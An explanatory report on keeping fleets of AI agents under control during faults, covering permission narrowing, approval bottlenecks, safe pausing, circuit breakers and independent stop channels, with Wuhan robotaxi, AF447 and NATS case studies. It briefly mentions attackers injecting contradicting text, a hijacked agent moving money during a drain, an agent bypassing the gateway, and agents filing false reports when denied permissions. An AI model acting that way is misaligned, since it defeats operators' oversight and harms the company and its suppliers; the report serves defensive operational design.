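Operators can quickly add "do not issue refunds" to every agent's instructions, but the instruction works only if the model reads, retains and follows it. A fault in the model could affect all three, and an attacker could write text that contradicts the instruction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) models a further problem, in which a limit drops out of the agent's working context while the operator's access policy stays the same. If the access system enforces that policy, the agent may attempt the forbidden action, but the attempt fails.

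The AWS design for graduated autonomy checks every tool call against rules outside the agent's software. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. An operator can therefore narrow a whole fleet's permissions by adding a prohibition, without editing every rule that grants access. In an emergency, a single rule that forbids everything takes effect within seconds.

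Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems, has two separate controls. Permissions determine what the agent can reach, and the run mode determines whether it asks before acting, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*. In Review mode, the agent might propose restarting an overloaded application and wait for a person to approve. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. *Execute mitigations* also describes a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor. Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of action that people consistently approve.

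An operator who switched to Review mode during an incident might think it restricts more than it does. The approval step covers only operations on Azure's infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails and post messages unless the customer has set up other controls. An earlier version of the page described a global setting that capped the autonomy of all the agent's tasks, so switching it to Review would have restrained them all. In the newer version, the global setting applies only to tasks with no mode of their own, and the operator has to change the rest individually. Operators need to check settings like these before an incident, because a product update can change what they do.

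### The approval trap

A manager who distrusts the agents may want a person to approve every action. In the example fleet, reviewers would receive 6,000 requests an hour but could decide only 400. After an hour, 5,600 would be waiting, and the last would wait 14 hours. Keeping up would take 300 reviewers, or the current reviewers would have to decide each request in 12 seconds. If the agents had to wait for each answer, 400 approvals an hour would keep only about 67 of the 1,000 working.

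The reviewers would probably also miss many of the dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task and answered the agent's requests. At one point, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more earlier requests.

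Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own at risk. A trained reviewer might do better. The decline over a session is still a warning for the example fleet, where each reviewer would receive 50 requests every ten minutes.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance stayed flat as sessions grew longer. Such a check could relieve reviewers during a burst if it doesn't share the fault. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, and bases the final decision on fixed rules. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is reasonable for one developer, but in a large fleet with the same rule, a shared fault could make hundreds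 of agents reach the limit and start asking people at about the same time.

Removing a class of action creates no approval requests. Suppose a tenth of the example fleet's actions, 600 an hour, are payments. Requiring approval for payments would send 600 extra cases an hour to a team with room for 100. If the operator removes the payment tool instead, the agents can still perform the other 5,400 actions an hour. Unpaid bills build up, but staff can deal with them together once they understand the fault.

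The agents also need an alternative to paying, or each refusal may turn into an exception. At the rates that Kaynar and colleagues found for denied permissions, 600 refused payments an hour would produce about 470 exceptions and 90 false reports. A suitable fallback is for the agent to save the payment as a held draft and move on. The AWS gateway also leaves forbidden tools off the list it shows agents, so agents are less likely to try those tools.

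Under both the Microsoft and AWS designs, narrowing permissions could send reviewers many requests at once. Microsoft's agent asks a person for temporary access when it lacks a permission, so taking permissions away can create requests. AWS sorts agents into four tiers by a score of their recent performance. Agents in the lowest tier can only read and list. Agents in the second can also make changes, but a person has to approve high-risk ones. Reviewers get a few more requests if one agent falls from the third tier to the second, but if a shared fault moves the whole fleet down, the requests arrive together, and the operator would do better to move the agents straight to the read-only tier.

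*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that people approve rules in advance instead of approving each action. The agent may then take an action on its own if the estimated probability that the action meets every condition of the rules reaches a threshold. This threshold depends on the action's severity and never falls as severity rises. In a degraded mode, the operator could raise the threshold for payments and leave it unchanged for lookups. During a silent fault, the estimated probability may itself be wrong, so banning payments outright is safer.

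### When nobody answers

Some actions will still need approval when no reviewer is free, and the system then has to act without approval, refuse or keep waiting. HiveMQ's default is to act after five minutes. The example in Microsoft's *Approval Workflows* also waits five minutes but then refuses, because a lack of response should not count as consent. In Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, an agent handling an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval.

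During the two-hour fault in the example fleet, 1,500 cases arrive each hour and reviewers settle 400. With a five-minute limit, the other 1,100 would expire, and the default would decide nearly three quarters of all cases:

| Default | Effect on the 1,100 expired cases an hour | Suitable for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | They go ahead unreviewed | Emergency stops and changes that staff can easily reverse | A burst removes human review when the agents are least reliable |
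| Refuse | The agents drop them | Payments, deletions and messages to customers | The problem that prompted the request continues |
| Hold | They stay in the queue | Work that can wait, such as expense claims | The backlog grows, and approval may come after the facts have changed |

Refusing a request by default can be unsafe. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line because the product has failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running, though stopping it may well be safer. Whoever sets the default should compare the harm each outcome would cause if nobody ever reviewed the request.

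Holding an action for approval creates a different risk, because the facts may change while the agent waits. If approval arrives six hours late, the agent has to check the facts again before acting, since somebody may have already paid the bill. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer before any default applies. That helps when the first reviewer is away, but when one failure makes many agents request approval at once, the second reviewer probably has a full queue too.

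### Triggers and the authority to use them

According to a post on the AWS partner blog, when a company has set no thresholds and named no owner, teams blame one another and nobody knows whether to pause the agent, restrict it or keep watching. AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written emergency procedures with triggers fixed in advance, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that staff don't have to debate the decision under pressure.

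That trigger would never go off during the larger fault in the example fleet, because exceptions rise to only 25% of actions (1,500 out of 6,000 an hour). The previous section's alarm on the number of exceptions would catch the fault within minutes. An operator can test a proposed trigger by running it on records from past incidents.

For a single tool or service, AWS suggests much faster automatic cutoffs, such as a 50% error rate within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row. These catch faults that produce errors or timeouts, but the trigger for a silent fault has to come from reference tasks or a comparison with independent records.

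Anyone on duty, including a reviewer who notices something odd, should be able to narrow permissions without first finding a manager. Microsoft lets only an agent's administrators approve its actions. That restriction makes sense for granting authority, but a similar restriction on removing it would slow the response. The person on duty also needs technical access to carry out the procedure. *The agent runbook your incident commander could not execute* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends listing the access each step requires and automatically checking that on-call staff have it. AWS warns against storing the procedure in a system that depends on the agents the procedure is meant to replace.

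Restoring an agent's authority should take more evidence than removing it, because restoring it by mistake can let irreversible harm resume, while a mistaken restriction usually causes some delay. In the AWS design, the third tier covers scores from 71 to 90. An agent must keep its score above 76 throughout a window of 50 actions to enter the tier, but loses it at 71. This gap also prevents an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth.

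These scores track individual agents and may react slowly to a shared fault. An agent in the example fleet takes six actions an hour, so it needs more than eight hours to complete 50 actions. AWS demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below a set floor, but reading wrong data doesn't necessarily lower that score. The operator therefore also needs triggers that cover the whole fleet.

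*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested rules of this kind in a simulation. After a sudden decline in an agent's reliability, the proposed policy left the agent with too much authority for an average of 0.81 of the next 20 time intervals. It did better than a symmetric rule in all 100 runs. But when a decline of about the same size took ten intervals or more, the policy was no better than leaving the agent's authority unchanged.

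### Flight-control laws

Airliners have long had degraded modes with defined steps. On an Airbus A330, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, according to rules called control laws. In normal law, the computers also keep the aircraft within safe limits. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes how these protections disappear in stages as equipment fails:

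| Control law | Example of a trigger | What the aircraft loses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Nothing |
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one air-data unit, which measures speed and altitude | Limits on pitch and automatic protection against stalling |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data units | Also the limit on bank angle |
| Direct | Failure of all three primary computers | All protections and the autopilot |
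| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | Computer control, while the pilots keep the aircraft level and reset the computers |

Engineers chose the triggers for these mode changes in advance, so nobody has to debate them in flight. Air France flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, went through one such change. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls changed to alternate law, as designed. But the crew did not recognise their situation or connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it.

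BEA describes two of the triggers for alternate 2. The computers reject a speed reading that differs too much from the other two, and they change to alternate 2 if the remaining two then disagree. They also change if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots within a second. The second trigger can detect a common-cause failure that the first would miss, since probes that ice up together may give similar readings.

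The A330's functions also return in different ways. After a fault clears, the autopilot stays off until a pilot presses a button. The flight director, which displays bars that guide the pilot's steering, comes back by itself about a second after valid readings return. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that these bars may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up, which caused the stall. The flight recorder had not stored the bars' movements, so investigators had to reconstruct them. Agent permissions should work like the autopilot, returning only when a person restores them, even if the failed component appears healthy again.

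A change of control law gives pilots more direct control and less protection from their own mistakes, whereas narrowing permissions restricts the agent further. The pilots are already in the cockpit of one aircraft, while each reviewer in the example fleet has 50 agents. An aircraft has to keep flying in every mode, but many agents can stop. The aircraft's computers can also compare three instruments that measure the same speed, but operators have no equally dependable way to measure a language model's judgement. In both cases, a fallback mode may fail when people need it if they have not practised using it.

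### A corrupted supplier feed

Suppose the example fleet's 600 payments an hour go to suppliers and average $2,000 each. The agents take the suppliers' bank details from a shared data feed. One night, the feed picks up wrong account numbers for the suppliers who receive 2% of the payments. The agents start paying at 8 a.m. At 10 a.m. a supplier asks about a missing payment, and staff find that the money went to an account the supplier has never used. By then the agents have sent 24 payments to wrong accounts without raising an exception.

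The company may never recover a payment to the wrong account, but most unpaid invoices can wait a day. The feed responds normally, so the fault affects judgement, and failover to another model would not help. The staff don't yet know whether the cause is a bad update or fraud.

One wrong account is weak evidence that the feed is corrupted. But if it is, the fleet is losing 12 payments, or $24,000, every hour. If holding all payments costs $500 an hour, narrowing permissions is worthwhile when the probability of corruption is above 500/24,000, or about 2%.

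The reviewer on duty removes the payment tool at the gateway for every agent that reads the feed. The agents keep matching invoices to orders and save each payment as a held draft. The operator also blocks changes to supplier records and stops renewing the agents' bank credentials, in case an agent can bypass the gateway.

Requiring approval for each payment would have failed even with enough reviewers, because they would have seen the account numbers from the corrupted feed, and a wrong number would have looked correct. A cap of $1,000 on each payment would have stopped the large losses but let the small ones continue. Pausing the whole fleet would have stopped 5,400 other actions an hour, most of them unrelated to bank details.

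A few suppliers need their money that day. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, published by Eftsure, which sells payment checks, recommends confirming new payees and changed bank details through an independent channel. Staff can do this by calling each supplier on a phone number recorded before the fault. Ordinary exceptions occupy 15 of the 20 reviewers. If each call takes 15 minutes, the other five can confirm 20 payments an hour, so somebody has to rank the urgent payments, perhaps starting with small firms that need the money for wages.

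If the evidence points to fraud, the operator revokes the agents' remaining credentials and pauses every agent that reads the feed. If engineers find and repair a faulty update, the payment tool still stays off until someone has checked the bank details against an independent source. Removing the tool does not stop payments that the agents have already sent to the bank but the bank has not yet completed.

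## Pausing agents safely

Unlike taking away one tool, pausing agents stops them altogether and leaves their work in whatever state it was in. A half-written letter can wait safely for a day, but a driverless taxi that stops in the middle lane of a ring road may put its passengers in more danger than it did while moving.

### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that its largest fleet in China, more than 1,000 cars, is in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from this fleet stopped in traffic across the city. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., and that traffic and transport officials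 responded with Apollo Go staff. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. That is about a tenth of the local fleet, though some of the other cars were probably off the road then.

Some of the cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads (Fortune, 2026). One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's app kept showing an active trip while customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Lu could open the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The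 trip, which usually takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

The emergency button worked for only some passengers. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger whose screen said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the button, and somebody answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. Another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system hung up each time, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). That passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

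The police reported no injuries. Wang notes that videos online showed other vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped taxis.

### What is known about the cause

Early on 1 April, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and said they were still investigating. The next day, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the city would publish its findings. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that the government had not disclosed the cause. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu still had not disclosed it either.

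Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers than a fault in the driving software. The voice message in Lu's car and what customer service told the other passenger both fit this explanation. But neither is a diagnosis, and a "network issue" could also mean that the servers had crashed. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states as fact that a lost connection was the cause but gives no source.

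It is also unclear whether the cars stopped on purpose. The Next Web wrote that they did not activate an emergency protocol. FintecDaily quotes an unnamed industry source who told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety check designed to halt the car. The blinking hazard lights and the message promising help suggest that at least some cars were following a procedure. Lu's car later moved out of the way, so it had not lost the ability to drive.

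### How regulators responded

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. At a meeting on 14 April, three national ministries told local authorities to inspect their driverless-vehicle programmes and improve their emergency response, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026).

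China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, reports that companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to new cities. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not failed, but their existing services kept running. Licensing resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June. Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars again in early July, some with safety drivers, and by August passengers could order rides in three outer districts.

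On 30 July, China also issued its first mandatory safety standard for cars that drive themselves under set conditions. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and includes rules on when and how a car should carry out a "minimal risk strategy", according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). A Baidu subsidiary helped draft it. Work on the standard began in 2025, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so it is at most partly a response to Wuhan.

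### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk strategy is a plan for reaching a minimal risk condition. The engineering society SAE International defines that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car with no driver has to reach it without human help. Under SAE's definition, the car can stop in its current lane, move out of traffic first, or return to its depot.

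Stopping in its lane keeps a taxi from hitting anything, but other vehicles can still hit it, and that risk depends on the road. A driver at 80 km/h covers about 33 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to react, and about 35 more while braking hard. Few drivers go that fast on a quiet side street, but on an elevated ring road, a driver who follows a lorry or comes round a bend may not see a stationary taxi from 70 metres away. The passengers can't safely walk away there, and the taxi may also block an ambulance.

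Stopping in lane can still be the best choice. If a car's cameras have failed, crossing two lanes to reach the roadside could be worse than staying put. Whether the Wuhan cars should have stopped in lane therefore depends on what failed. If they lost only their connection to Baidu, they could presumably still see the road, and Zhu's view that they should have pulled over is hard to dispute. If the fault impaired the driving software, pulling over might have been dangerous.

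Draft Chinese rules from February 2026 cover cars that need a human driver on standby. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system may move the car to a place where it doesn't hinder traffic before stopping, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). A draft United Nations regulation uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". It will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the United Nations (2026). SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft rules, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition, but not a case where the car reaches it in an unsafe place. A taxi parked across a motorway lane might therefore not appear in the safety statistics.

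A stop that is tolerable for one car can become dangerous when 100 cars stop at once. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that new rules in Shanghai require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. The guide was compiled with the help of language models and carries a warning that it is not authoritative. A company with a few crews can meet that deadline for a single breakdown. If each car takes a crew half an hour, including the drive, 25 crews would need two hours to clear 100 cars.

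### A payment interrupted halfway

Pausing a software agent partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose an agent in the example fleet pays a supplier $2,000 by debiting the company's account and then crediting the supplier's account, which a different system holds. If one database held both accounts, it could treat the two steps as a single transaction that either happens completely or has no effect. Separate systems rarely offer this, so a pause between the steps leaves the company's account debited and the supplier unpaid.

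When the agent resumes, it may have no reliable record of which steps it completed. Starting again is safe only if the steps are idempotent, which means that repeating them has no further effect. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but subtracting $2,000 from a balance is not, because repeating it subtracts another $2,000.

Engineers can make a debit idempotent by attaching a key, a unique label for that step of that payment. The receiving system keeps a list of the keys it has already processed. If a request arrives with a key on the list, the system returns the earlier result and moves no money.

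| Where the pause fell | Start again without keys | Start again with the same keys |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debit | Correct | Correct |
| Between the debit and the credit | The company pays $4,000 and the supplier receives $2,000 | Correct |
| After the credit, before the agent recorded it | The company pays $4,000 and the supplier receives $4,000 | Correct |

The software around the agent should build the key that identifies each payment, for example from the invoice number and the name of the step. If the language model generates the key, it may generate a different one on the second attempt, and the receiving system will treat the repeat as a new payment. Some payment services delete old keys after a day or so, so after a longer pause the agent has to look up the payment before repeating anything.

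The alternative to finishing the payment is to reverse it with a compensating action, here a $2,000 credit to the company's account. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this approach in 1987 for long database operations, which they called sagas. A saga is a series of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If the series stops after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

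A paused agent should finish a partly completed task if the original decision can still be trusted, and reverse it if not. Suppose the agent was paying a supplier's invoice. If the only problem was an outage at the payment service, the invoice is still due and the agent should finish the payment later. If the agent took the supplier's bank details from a corrupted feed, finishing would send the money to a stranger, so the agent should reverse the payment.

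Reversing a step has its own hazards. The original credit may still be delayed in the network when the agent returns the money, and then both the company and the supplier end up with $2,000. To prevent this, the supplier's system has to cancel the key before the agent returns the money, so that it refuses a late credit. The compensating action also needs its own key, because a second interruption could cause the agent to repeat it. Some steps can't be fully reversed. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the customer has still read the first one.

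### The order of a pause

A pause that leaves the work in a safe state goes through several steps, and their order matters:

1. Refuse new tasks. The queue stops handing out work, and scheduled jobs wait.
2. Let short, safe steps finish. Completing a two-second update is easier than working out later whether it happened.
3. Record progress. The software saves the steps completed, the keys used, the information behind each decision and the next step planned.
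4. Complete or undo half-done changes, using keys and compensating actions.
5. Release locks. A lock stops other programs from changing a record while an agent works on it.
6. Withdraw the agents' credentials.
7. Cancel scheduled retries, and stop any sub-agents that the agents have started.

If an agent releases its lock before completing or undoing a change, another program may read a half-finished record and act on it. If the operator withdraws the agent's credentials before the cleanup, the agent can no longer undo its changes, for example by returning a $2,000 payment. The operator holds retries at the start of the pausing procedure, because a retry that runs during the cleanup could repeat a step the agent has just reversed. The operator then deletes them at the end so that none remain after the pause.

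Many locks expire automatically so that a crashed program can't block a record forever. A paused agent may therefore resume as if it still held a lock that another program has since taken. It should request the lock again and reread the record before changing anything.

The third step is harder for a language-model agent than for ordinary software, because much of the agent's plan exists only in the text of its current session. In March 2026, an Anthropic bug discarded the earlier reasoning of any session that sat idle for over an hour, which would have affected every agent that an operator paused for longer than that. A record kept outside the session in a fixed format would survive such a bug and would also let a different agent or a person take over.

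Sub-agents are easy to miss. If a lead agent has divided a job among five others, pausing the leader doesn't stop them, and the leader can no longer tell them to stop. The operator needs a register that lists every sub-agent from the moment it starts, along with the agent that started it.

### Draining and immediate stops

In a draining stop, agents take no new work but finish what they have started. In an immediate stop, the operator cuts them off and sorts out the unfinished work afterwards. The first five steps above describe a draining stop that limits what the agents may finish.

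Whether to stop agents immediately or let them finish their current tasks depends on which would do more harm. Let f be the chance that a task in progress will do harm if it finishes, h the cost of that harm, and c the cost of cleaning up an interrupted task. An immediate stop is better when fh > c. In the previous section's example of a corrupted supplier feed, 2% of payments went to wrong accounts and the average payment was $2,000, so each payment the agents finished would lose $40 on average. If cleaning up an interrupted payment takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, it costs $10, so the operator should stop the payments immediately. If the failed component is instead the parcel carrier's tracking feed, which payments don't depend on, f is close to zero and the agents can finish the payments.

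Loud faults therefore usually call for draining, and a task that needs the failed service can save its progress and wait. During a silent fault, the operator should immediately stop any irreversible action that relies on the suspect component, but can let the agents finish their other work. An environmental fault calls for draining into a safe state. For a car, that means reaching a parking place, as Waymo's cars still had to do after the company suspended its San Francisco service.

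A hostile fault calls for withdrawing the agents' credentials and then stopping them immediately, even though this prevents them from cleaning up. An attacker who controls an agent could use the extra minutes of a draining stop to move more money. After the stop, staff or separate software with its own credentials must complete or reverse the unfinished work.

Draining also needs a deadline, since a stuck task may never finish. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in data centres, signals a program to shut down and by default kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds. That is ample time to finish serving a web page, but far too short for an agent halfway through a ten-minute task. In the example fleet, which takes 6,000 actions an hour, about 200 actions are under way at any moment if each lasts exactly two minutes. About 150 of them would still be unfinished after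 a 30-second drain, and none after a two-minute drain.

### Circuit breakers

Engineers often automate small pauses with a circuit breaker, a piece of software that sits between a program and a service it calls. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his 2007 book *Release It!*. Its states take their names from electrical switches, in which a closed circuit lets current flow:

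| State | What happens to calls | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All calls go through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open it |
| Open | Every call fails at once, without reaching the service | After a set time, it becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few trial calls go through | Success closes it, and failure opens it again |

An open breaker saves the agents from waiting for a service that won't answer, and it saves the struggling service from their retries.

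In a large fleet, a single breaker at the gateway opens much sooner than separate breakers in each agent. The example fleet makes 600 payments an hour, so each of its 1,000 agents makes one about every 100 minutes. If every agent had its own breaker, set to open after five failed payments in a row, and didn't retry, each breaker would take more than eight hours to open. A shared breaker at the gateway handles ten payments a minute and would open within about half a minute. It can also test the service with a single trial payment, whereas a thousand separate breakers could become half-open at nearly the same time and send a thousand trial payments to a service that has barely recovered.

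A silent fault produces no failures for the circuit breaker to count, so the breaker stays closed. If a person opens it because the data is wrong, the automatic trial call will succeed and the breaker will close again with the data still wrong. For silent and hostile faults, the breaker should therefore have a manual setting that keeps it open until a person closes it.

### How much of the fleet to pause

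The operator can pause the use of one tool, the agents that serve one group of customers, every agent on one version of a model, or the whole fleet. The dependency map shows these options. If 400 of the example fleet's agents run a model version released that morning, and almost all the exceptions come from them, pausing those 400 stops 2,400 actions an hour and lets the other 3,600 continue. Pausing only the agents that serve one group of customers makes sense when the fault is in that group's data, such as one client's price list.

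An operator can pause a narrow group, such as every agent on version 5.2, only if the control system already records which version each agent is running, including agents that have switched to a backup model. Without that record, the operator must either pause the whole fleet or search slowly through it for the affected agents.

Early in an incident, the evidence often fits several possible groups of affected agents. If the possible harm is irreversible, the operator can pause the largest plausible group and release agents as evidence shows they are unaffected. If the work is urgent and mistakes are easy to correct, it is better to pause a small group first.

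False alarms add to the disruption from wide pauses. Suppose an alarm automatically pauses the whole example fleet for half an hour. A threshold of 40 exceptions in five minutes gives about one false alarm a day, so the fleet would lose 2% of its working time. A threshold of 45 gives one every 17 days, which would reduce the loss to about 0.1%. Most companies could accept that if the agents stop cleanly and the work can wait. But if each stop leaves 200 actions half-finished, and a tenth of them need a quarter of an hour of staff time, staff would spend five hours on repairs after every false alarm. A false alarm that halts a fleet of taxis in traffic could injure someone. An operator with a better pause procedure can therefore pause more readily on weak evidence.

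### A stop channel that works during the fault

The fault that makes agents fail may also cut the connection that carries an operator's stop command. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, the broken connection that halted Baidu's cars would also have made it harder for its staff to move them.

The controls for pausing a fleet of agents can depend on systems that are also failing. A stop command sent through the ordinary task queue waits behind thousands of tasks. A command written into the agents' instructions may not work if the model is failing. Staff can't use even a well-designed control panel if they have to sign in through the company login service and that service is down.

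The stop channel should therefore share as little as possible with the agents it stops. It might use a separate network connection and emergency accounts that don't rely on the usual login. It should act at the gateway, or at the bank, which may be able to block outgoing payments after a phone call. To check this, the operator can add a column for the stop channel to the dependency map and look for rows it shares with the agents.

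Short-lived credentials expire unless a service renews them, so they need no stop command. A general permit to act can work the same way. When it expires, agents stop every kind of action, even if no message can reach them. With either method, a failure of the renewing service can pause the whole fleet. Longer permits reduce the risk of such accidental stops but also delay deliberate ones.

An agent that loses its permit or its connection needs a locally stored procedure for reaching a safe state by itself, and enough remaining authority to finish it. A payment agent, for example, might be allowed to return a debit but not to make a new one. According to 凤凰网's July commentary, the version of China's safety standard submitted for approval in June contains a similar rule for cars. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car has to find a reasonable course of action with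 its own systems. TechNode reports that the published standard also covers remote assistance. If a car that met such a rule lost its connection on an elevated road, it could drive on to the next safe place to stop.

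## Returning work to people

A paused agent leaves its task undone, and somebody may have to finish it. So far the people in the example fleet have mostly answered agents' questions, which takes about three minutes per question. Taking over a task is slower, because a person has to find the records, work out what to do, do it and write down the result.

### What 20 people can do

Suppose the operator pauses all 1,000 agents and people take over their combined 6,000 actions an hour. If each action takes a person 15 minutes, the 20 reviewers can complete 80 an hour, or about 1.3% of the work. Doing all of it would take 1,500 people. Over an eight-hour shift, the 20 reviewers would complete 640 of 48,000 actions.

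Even that rate assumes the reviewers have nothing else to do, which is roughly true in a full pause because stopped agents raise no new exceptions. If the operator removes only the payment tool, handling ordinary exceptions leaves only five reviewers free, and they can complete 20 of the 600 payments that fall due each hour. Even if each task took only five minutes, the whole team would do only 4% of what the agents did.

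The plan for a pause therefore has to set out which work people will do, which will wait and which the company will refuse. Without such a plan, staff will probably take tasks in order of arrival, or do whatever the most persistent customer asks for. Staff can't sort the work by hand during the fault, because reading each of the 6,000 tasks that arrive every hour for just ten seconds would take nearly 17 hours of staff time and occupy almost the whole team. Software has to do the first sort, using deadlines and amounts that the system recorded before the fault.

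### The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

Britain's air traffic control service had to fall back on people in this way on a public holiday in August 2023, one of its busiest days of the year. The automation that failed was conventional software, not AI agents, but its work passed to staff who normally did a tiny part of it. The service's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed a panel to investigate.

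The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. At 8:32 a.m., its flight plan reached the system that extracts the British part of each route for controllers. The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because a European agency had added them to the route later. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the flight left UK airspace long before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers corrupt data.

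The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way. Both systems were out of action within about 20 seconds. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which would have protected them from a fire or a power cut, but they ran the same software.

Staff then typed in flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, or 7.5% of the roughly 800 an hour that the automatic system processed in a busy period. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry. The centre at Prestwick had terminals too, but its staff had trained only to make minor edits.

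Controllers already had data for the next four hours of flights, but engineers had less than four hours to find a repair before flights had to be limited. Flights change their speed, route and departure time, and with the automatic system down, people had to type in every change. CAA reports an estimate by NATS, the company that runs the service, that after about two hours the changes come faster than people can enter them. Limits also have to start well before the stored data runs out because aircraft already in the air can't wait for a departure slot. NATS found in its own investigation that staff had disagreed about how much time the four hours gave them, with some expecting limits only near the end.

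| Time | Limit on flights in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | 360 an hour, about 75% of expected demand |
| 12:30 p.m. | 60 an hour |
| 1:00 p.m. | 30 an hour |
| 3:24 to 6:03 p.m. | Eased in steps, then removed |

People could enter 60 plans an hour, but the limit fell below that because they were spending most of their effort on updates to flights already on their way. They entered data for the aircraft closest to UK airspace first. They also looked for individual flights that could safely depart outside the limits, and exempted 365 of them.

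The fallback was safe, since neither investigation found that the failure had caused a safety incident, but it had very little capacity. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Part of the delay came from how the company escalated the problem. The engineering roster followed planned maintenance, not the number of flights, so the on-call specialist was at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Restarts kept failing because a queue resent the same flight plan each time the system reconnected. The engineers contacted the manufacturer after more than four hours, and the manufacturer found a solution in about 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

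Airlines and airports complained most about the lack of warning. The first formal notice went out at 10:45 a.m., more than two hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of it from the BBC. Most told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare, even if the fault had proved brief. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. An operator that expects to delay or refuse most of its work has more reason to warn early, because customers can sometimes make other arrangements, though they may also overreact. At 8:30 that evening, after all limits had been lifted, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of about 20 because airlines had already cancelled so many flights.

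Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent the Los Angeles plan to a person and carried on with the rest. A rewrite in 2021 had left out the check that made this possible, so one plan that a person could have dealt with led to a shortfall of about 740 plans an hour.

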